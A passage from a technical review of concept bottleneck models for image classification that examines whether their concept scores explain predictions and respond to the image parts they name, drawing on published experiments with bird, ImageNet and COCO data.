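The case for such models is strong if the aim is to classify accurately and let people correct the concepts, but weaker if the user wants to know why the model chose a species. The unnamed neurons raise accuracy from about 48% to 73%, yet the list of 22 concepts leaves them out. Even when the named concepts have large weights, the unnamed neurons could still decide the prediction, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones.

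Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage only partly explains its predictions. This is true of the bird, since 22 concepts can't fully describe what makes it that species. But if a model passes only thresholded labels to its class predictor, those labels and the predictor's weights fully explain the prediction, even when it is wrong.

As a compromise, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed binary concepts to a hard bottleneck. A small extra network can estimate the values of these unnamed concepts from the named ones alone, which gives a second prediction that doesn't use the side channel's additional information from the image. If the two predictions for a photograph differ, the named concepts were not enough to explain the one made with the side channel.

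### Deleting and replacing concepts

If an explanation lists the concepts that mattered, deleting them should change the prediction and keeping only them should preserve it. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, on a bottleneck built on CLIP. Their model gives the image and each class name a value for every concept and sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies the image's value by the class name's value for each concept and adds up the five largest products. Concepts that are inactive at a threshold of 0.5 therefore contribute nothing, unlike "hooked bill" in the two-photograph example.

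The table shows species accuracy on CUB, where the unchanged model gets 76.5%. The random concepts come from those that contributed positively to the prediction.

| Number of concepts | Keep only the top ones | Keep only random ones | Delete the top ones | Delete random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
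| 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

The top concepts matter much more to the model's prediction than random ones. On ImageNet, too, keeping only the top three concepts gave 79.2% accuracy, close to the model's usual 81.7%, while keeping three random ones gave 54.9%.

Keeping five concepts preserves accuracy almost by design, because the model adds up only five products per class. The predicted class keeps its total, and the other classes' totals cannot rise. The rows for one and two concepts are therefore more informative. Keeping only the top concept preserves about half of the accuracy, so the prediction usually depends on more than that concept.

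Deletion tests also don't depend on what the concepts are called. A bottleneck that uses random strings as concepts can classify well, and deleting its largest contributions would lower its accuracy too. Passing the test shows that the listed neurons drove the prediction, but not that the neuron labelled "grey leg" responds to grey legs.

Shi and colleagues also replaced all concept values with yes-or-no labels. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 58.6% on CUB and from 81.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet. The labels came from an object detector, not from thresholding the model's own scores, so the drop reflects both the loss of each concept's strength and a change in which concepts are active.

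Another test separates the effects of these changes. When Shi and colleagues kept the original values for the concepts that the detector had found and set the others to zero, accuracy fell to 52.5% on CUB and 50.7% on ImageNet. Losing the concepts' strengths can't explain this drop, so the model must have relied on many concepts that the detector didn't mark as present. Some of them were probably visible in the image. When people checked strongly active concepts that the detector had not searched for, they found that 72.9% were present.

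A more direct test of a concept list would replace each score with the model's own label and count how often the predicted class stays the same. In the two-photograph example, the class stays the same for only one photograph.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Intervening means changing a concept to its true value and recomputing the prediction. If the prediction depends on the concepts, correcting the wrong ones should improve it. Koh and colleagues introduced this test for concept bottleneck models and found that intervening improves predictions much more for some models than for others.

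If the class predictor uses scores, a user can enter 1 for a present concept or 0 for an absent one. With logits, there is no obvious number to enter, because a score of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile of that neuron's logits over the training images, and the logit of an absent concept to the 5th percentile.

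This rule treats rare and common concepts differently. The rarest concepts on CUB are present in about 5% of photographs. If the neuron ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile lies on the border between photographs with and without such a concept, so marking it "present" gives it a value that barely counts as present. For a concept found in 40% of photographs, the same rule gives a value that only the top eighth of the photographs with the concept exceed.

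Koh and colleagues suspected that the arbitrary percentiles partly explain why interventions helped their joint model less than their independent one. Their joint model with sigmoid scores responded better to interventions, though it made more species errors before any correction (0.224 against 0.199). Independent training also makes interventions more effective because the class predictor learns from the true annotations, the same kind of values that a user later enters.

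Because of leakage, correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. A user who changes "fur" from 0.97 to 1 for a dog may turn the prediction into "cat", because the model identified the dog by the difference between the "fur" and "tail" values. Havasi and colleagues found that correcting more concepts made soft sequential and joint models worse but improved hard models. One of Koh and colleagues' models, which graded arthritis from knee X-rays, was trained with too small a weight on the concept loss. Replacing every concept with its true value slightly increased that model's error.

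Shi and colleagues tried a gentler correction, raising the value of each concept that the detector had found. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet. On CUB, the correction fixed 61% of the mistakes but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong, and a correction four times as strong lowered accuracy to 71.7%. When they shuffled the labels among the neurons, accuracy on CUB was only 53.5%, so the benefit depends on matching each name to the right neuron, which a deletion test can't show.

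The size of the gain is less convincing because the detector searched only for concepts associated with the image's class, so the labels can partly reveal that class. In a separate check on ImageNet, just deleting the concepts the detector had not searched for raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as the correction did.

If correcting a model's concepts improves its predictions, that also doesn't prove that the original prediction rested on them. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept loss, but with a loss computed after replacing 22 of its neurons with true concept values. Correcting those neurons then improved its predictions, although the class predictor also received plenty of other information from the rest of the layer. Interventions show that a class predictor can use a concept when someone supplies its value. Whether it used the concept for a particular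 photograph can only be determined by examining the contributions to the original prediction.

### Turning labels into rules

Some methods also turn the labels into a logical rule for each class. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that learns how relevant each concept is to a class. A penalty pushes the network to rely on only a few concepts. To extract a rule, the method thresholds the concept scores at 0.5, joins the labels of the relevant concepts in each image with "and", and then joins the combinations from different images with "or". For the two-photograph model, the result could be "if the wing is black and the bill is not hooked, then species A".

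The usual test of such a rule is its fidelity, the share of images on which the rule and the network give the same answer. Accuracy compares the rule's answer with the true class, so a rule that copies the network's mistakes can have high fidelity but low accuracy.

Like concept accuracy, fidelity can be high despite disagreement on images inside a class, because there is agreement on the many images outside it. Suppose the scores for "black wing" and "hooked bill" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule then applies to 25% of photographs, and the model predicts species A for only half of these, but fidelity is still 86%. A rule that never predicted species A would have the same fidelity, so it helps to check how often the model agrees when the rule applies.

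The information lost by thresholding the scores matters less when they are close to 0 or 1. If every score in this example were below 0.1 or above 0.9, the rule would always agree with the model. Overconfident scores are poorly calibrated, but they make the labels a better summary of the class predictor's input.

Moving the threshold can also raise the rule's fidelity. With the evenly spread scores, counting "hooked bill" as active from 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises fidelity from 86% to 95%. Photograph 1, with a score of 0.45, now has an active hooked bill and photograph 2 doesn't, so the two lists differ and the rule gives the same species as the model for both. But if the scores are calibrated, a hooked bill with a score between 0.25 and 0.5 is absent more often than present, so the threshold that best reflects the model's reasons would put more wrong labels on the list.

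## Does a concept score respond to the part of the image it names?

Class-level annotations mark "grey leg" as present even in photographs where the legs are hidden, so training favours a neuron that recognises the species from its head over one that responds only to legs. The neuron's predictions can be correct, calibrated and stable without using any information from the leg.

Researchers test this either by looking for the image region that produced a score or by changing part of the image and measuring whether the score changes.

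### Saliency maps and marked body parts

A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on one output. The simplest kind uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, averages these slopes while a baseline image x′, such as noise, gradually turns into the photograph x:

influence of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope along the way

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied three saliency methods to joint and independent models on CUB, using photographs whose concepts both models predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and all three methods' maps for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often have similar maps, even when one concerns the breast and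 another the bill.

These examples are suggestive, but saliency maps are weak evidence. The 2021 paper itself raises doubts about whether existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks. A slope describes how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the score, not how removing the leg would. If a score is 0.999, its slope is almost zero even when the score depends entirely on the leg. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) adds that a saliency map explains only one prediction, so it can't show what the model generally treats as a grey leg.

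*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an alternative that generates versions of the photograph with the concept strengthened or weakened and finds the pixels that differ. Large changes to the concept also alter correlated features, so the method looks for regions that differ after both small and larger changes.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept scores respond to the body parts they name in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They cropped each CUB photograph to the bird and used Grad-CAM++, a saliency method, to find the point with the most influence on a concept score. They then centred a box of 90 × 90 pixels on that point and checked whether it contained the named body part. For ordinary bottlenecks, the box contained the part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the image network.

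If the images are the usual 224 pixels wide, the box covers 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed box would contain the part at most 16% of the time. The three vision transformers in the test did no better than that, though Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks and may be bad at locating the evidence a transformer uses. Huang and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on a saliency map. An ordinary bottleneck scored "gray forehead" at 86.4% for one photograph, and still at 82.7% after they removed the bird's head.

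### Changing the image inside and outside the part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if its score depends only on that region. They propose three measures, each averaged over concepts:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that someone can cause by altering pixels outside the local region.
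- Locality intervention is the largest difference in score between the image and another real image with the same true value for the concept.
- Locality masking is the change in the score after blacking out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

The second measure is weak evidence about grounding on its own. A network that recognised every species and copied that species' class-level annotations would give the same score to all photographs with the same annotation, so its locality intervention would be zero.

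Raman and colleagues first tested drawings with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent, so looking at other positions could not help a model predict the shape at a given one. Every model learned the concepts perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 and rose above 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks had more leakage even when the number of parameters stayed the same. The test deliberately altered the rest of the image to change a concept's score, with no limit on the size of the alterations, so it shows that the rest of the image can affect a score, but not that it usually does.

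Masking is closer to ordinary use. The table shows the average change in concept scores on CUB and COCO. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Model | CUB, named part hidden | CUB, other part hidden | COCO, named object hidden | COCO, other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
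| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the named part had almost the same effect as hiding another part. The average changes are small partly because absent concepts already score low, so comparing the columns is more informative than looking at the size of the changes. Raman and colleagues also enlarged the mask around the tail to a radius of 30% of the image width, and confident predictions about the tail still changed little.

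They recommend CEMs and probabilistic bottlenecks, which had lower leakage on the drawings. However, when objects in COCO images were masked, hiding the named object changed the probabilistic model's score by only 0.024, although this was three times the change from hiding another object. Such a small change makes the score weak evidence that the named object is present.

### When the training data separate the concepts

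A theorem by Raman and colleagues describes how a model can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose the model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict "grey leg". A clue is a value of a known concept that occurs in at least a fraction β of images and, when it occurs, gives the right answer for "grey leg" with a probability of at least 1 − α. With s clues, some predictor that ignores the leg has an error of at most

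α + (1 − β)^s

The first term accounts for misleading clues and the second for images without any clue. If there are 20 clues, each present in 20% of images and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.8²⁰, or about 0.06. The second term is valid only if the clues occur independently, because 20 copies of the same clue would all be missing from the same 80% of images.

Bird concepts are correlated, and class-level annotations make each one even easier to predict from the others. Once a few concepts identify the species, they determine all the rest exactly.

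More varied data should therefore help, and Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found that it does. They generated 10,000 images of three playing cards, with one concept per card, and measured how much of the positive influence on a concept score came from the named card. When the cards appeared in many combinations, the share was 70% to 80% for most concepts. In a network trained without concept annotations, it was 30% to 40%, about the third expected if all three cards mattered equally.

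They also made a version with only six fixed hands, so that all images of a class had the same cards, as with class-level annotations. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most scores no longer depended mainly on the card they named. The Two and Four of Hearts always appeared together, so nothing in training distinguished them. The Four of Spades appeared in two different hands, and its score did depend on that card.

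The results were weaker on real chest X-rays with image-level annotations. Saliency maps differed between findings, but even for the best-located findings, just under 40% of the positive influence fell inside the areas radiologists had marked. Concept bottlenecks can therefore learn grounded concepts without a special architecture, but accurate labels for each image don't guarantee that they will.

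### Scores that can only come from a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency maps by building models in which each concept score comes from one patch of known size. They used BagNets, image networks that compute the features at each position from a small square of pixels and nothing else. A separate layer for each concept turns these features into a vector z, and the concept score is the largest cosine between z and a learned concept vector p:

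s = max over all positions of cos(z, p)

The models were trained only on class-level concept annotations, without a class loss. A linear probe then measured how much the trained models' concept scores reveal about the species.

| Image network | Region behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
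| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Shrinking the region from the whole image to 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore comes from a wider context. Some of this context is legitimate, since a striped back or wing outline may not fit into such a patch. With the smallest patches, concept accuracy fell below the roughly 80% that a model would get by marking every concept inactive. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the network may also change more than the size of the region.

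Limiting a model to small image patches doesn't keep species information out if the model is also trained to classify species. Adding the class loss to BagNet-33 raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55%, although its concept accuracy fell sharply.

The patches also let researchers check where a score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues counted a hit if the centre of the highest-scoring patch was within 34 pixels of the marked position of the named body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, with the body part visible.

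| Body part | Hits, class-level annotations | Hits, image-level annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers 7% of the image, so a random position would be a hit at most 7% of the time. With class-level annotations, tail and leg concepts had a lower hit rate than that because their scores came mostly from the bird's head, which predicts a species' annotated tail colour as well as its crown colour.

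Image-level annotations weakened this shortcut for the body and wing but hardly helped with legs, which are thin and often near the edge of the image. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same attribute on different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part. The patch was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with class-level annotations and 56.9% with image-level ones, compared with 50% by chance.

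### Blurring or deleting the named part

The blurring test works for any architecture, so Saralajew and colleagues ran it on both the CEM and the BagNet-33 model. They also blurred random areas and unrelated parts for comparison. The table shows the average fall in the score of a present concept. The two comparison values are calculated from the differences they report. CEM scores run from 0 to 1 and BagNet-33 scores from −1 to 1, so the falls are comparable only within a column.

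| | CEM | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|
| Named part blurred | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| Random area blurred | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Predicted species changed after blurring the named part | 19.4% | 29.1% |

The CEM's scores fell about equally whether the blur covered the named part or an unrelated one, even though the predicted species often changed. This may be partly because the sigmoid turns large changes in a confident concept's logit into small changes in its score. If a logit falls from 7 to 3, the score falls by only 0.05, so the CEM could react internally to the missing part without any visible change in the concept list. Some predictions may also change because the blurred image looks unnatural.

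The BagNet-33 model responded much more strongly, but often to the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts that name them by only 0.135. A score can therefore depend on a small region of the image that is not the part its concept names.

Models that learn from vision-language models have the same problem. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concept bottlenecks rest on an implicit assumption that their concept representations can locate a concept as well as detect it. Jeon and colleagues tested this in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* by setting all pixels in a box around the named part to zero. On CUB, LF-CBM's concept scores kept 87% of their value on average and VLG-CBM's kept 90%. On photographs of skin disease, where they deleted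 the lesion, the scores kept 81% and 89% respectively.

The percentages depend on the scale, because Jeon and colleagues applied a sigmoid to values that are not logits of a probability in LF-CBM. The percentages and the average differences together imply that LF-CBM's scores on CUB fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, so at a threshold of 0.5 the typical concept would stay active after its body part had disappeared.

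VLG-CBM kept more of its score than LF-CBM did, even though VLG-CBM's training labels come from an object detector's boxes. Neither these labels nor the model's high precision ensures that the neuron uses the pixels inside a box.

### Why many concepts fire together

In an ordinary bottleneck, all concept neurons share one feature vector, so changing its length scales all their logits by the same factor. If three concepts have logits of 1, 0.5 and −1, tripling the vector's length changes their scores from 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27 to 0.95, 0.82 and 0.05.

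Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of a photograph's feature vector and the number of concepts with extreme scores. The correlation vanished when they fixed the feature vector's length at 1, but remained at 0.520 when they fixed only the lengths of the concepts' weight vectors. A clear view of the head could therefore make the model more confident about "grey leg" by lengthening the feature vector that all the concepts share, without providing any evidence about the leg.

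Fixing both lengths to remove their effect reduced this model's species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that the length carries information about the species. But their ResNet50 model also compares only angles, and it predicted species from its concept scores with 72% accuracy when each concept had a separate layer and 65% when the concepts shared one. The drop may therefore have more to do with how they trained the first model than with ignoring length.

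### What better grounding costs

Several remedies improve grounding considerably, usually with little loss of species accuracy. Each row of the table uses a different test, so the rows can't be compared. The first row averages over eight image networks, and the last compares Jeon and colleagues' model, LCBM, with VLG-CBM.

| Remedy | Part correctly located | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part prototypes (Huang and colleagues) | 19% → 59% | 79.3% → 81.5% |
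| Image-level annotations (Saralajew and colleagues) | 42% → 48% | 43% → 25% |
| Body parts marked in 27 images (Ramachandram) | 8% → 53% | 86.4% → 88.5% |
| Body parts marked in all training images (Ramachandram) | 8% → 70% | 86.4% → 88.9% |
| Prototypes guided by CLIP (LCBM) | 54% → 72% | 76.5% → 75.2% |

Ordinary networks average the features from all positions before predicting concepts, which mixes the features of one part, such as a leg, with those of everything else in the image. Huang and colleagues replace this average with 2,000 part prototypes, learned vectors that are each matched to the most similar position in the image. The model predicts concepts from the strengths of these matches. Additional losses keep the features aligned with the image and push concepts about the same part towards the same region.

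Huang and colleagues' model locates concepts with its own prototype maps, whereas the older models needed Grad-CAM++, so better maps may explain some of the gain. A deletion test supports the rest of the gain. When the researchers removed the relevant part of the image, concept accuracy fell much more in their full model than in a version without the additional loss terms, although both had been about equally accurate before.

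LCBM has one prototype per concept and uses CLIP to suggest which concepts match each patch of the image. It doesn't need marked body parts, but inherits CLIP's weaknesses with fine details. Its concept scores kept 79% of their value after the named part was removed.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) fixes in advance which body part each concept may use. The model has 12 attention maps, one per part, and "grey leg" can only use the features that the leg map selects. The maps don't line up with the right parts on their own, but marking the parts in 27 training images gave three quarters of the benefit of marking them in all 5,394.

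This ensures that the score for "grey leg" uses the features at the positions the leg map selects, but those features may not describe only the leg. They come from DINOv3, a vision transformer in which every position exchanges information with the rest of the image, so, unlike features from a BagNet, they may also contain information about the head. The method also needs a list of parts and works best with one object in a fairly standard pose.

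A model that locates parts well can still give poorly calibrated concept scores. Ramachandram's jointly trained model located 70.8% of parts and recognised 89.0% of the species, but its concept calibration error was 0.221. Sequential training reduced the error to 0.020, but the model then located only 64.2% of parts and recognised 77.1% of the species.

Colamonaco and colleagues use a stricter method. They cut the image into parts, hide everything outside a part, and match each part to a learned example whose concepts the user can inspect and correct. The hidden pixels can't influence that part's concepts. But Saralajew and colleagues point out that on CUB the model treats the whole image as a single part, so pixels from the head can still influence a concept about the leg.

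### Is it wrong to use the rest of the bird?

An experienced birdwatcher who recognises a species can tell you its leg colour even when tall grass hides the legs. If the aim is to estimate the bird's traits, a model can reasonably do the same with a calibrated guess from the head, and ignoring such context would make its labels less accurate. Training on class-level annotations rewards this kind of inference. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the colour of a hidden tail requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the chest.

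They reply that such predictions reflect correlations instead of the presence of the concept, which makes them less robust and undermines them as explanations. This becomes a problem when a user mistakes an inferred label for an observation. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a species from the head, and grey legs are four times as likely in this species as in the only alternative. If the model detected grey legs from the legs, the odds would rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%. If it inferred them from the head, the probability should stay at 90%, and a user who raises it counts the same evidence twice.

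The inference is also least reliable for the birds whose legs most need checking. A hybrid can have the head of one species and the legs of another, and a model that relies on the head will give high scores to the leg concepts of the first species. Furby and colleagues give a medical example of this problem, in which a radiologist who sees the concept "fracture" may assume that the model used the same features of the X-ray as a person would, and so overlook something or take irrelevant features into account.

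Poor grounding can also make corrections misleading. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the "grey leg" score actually depends on the head, the class predictor learns to use it as evidence about the head. A user who looks at the leg and changes the score is then giving the predictor information about the leg, which it will use as if it were about the head. They did not test such corrections, so it is unknown how often this leads to a wrong species.
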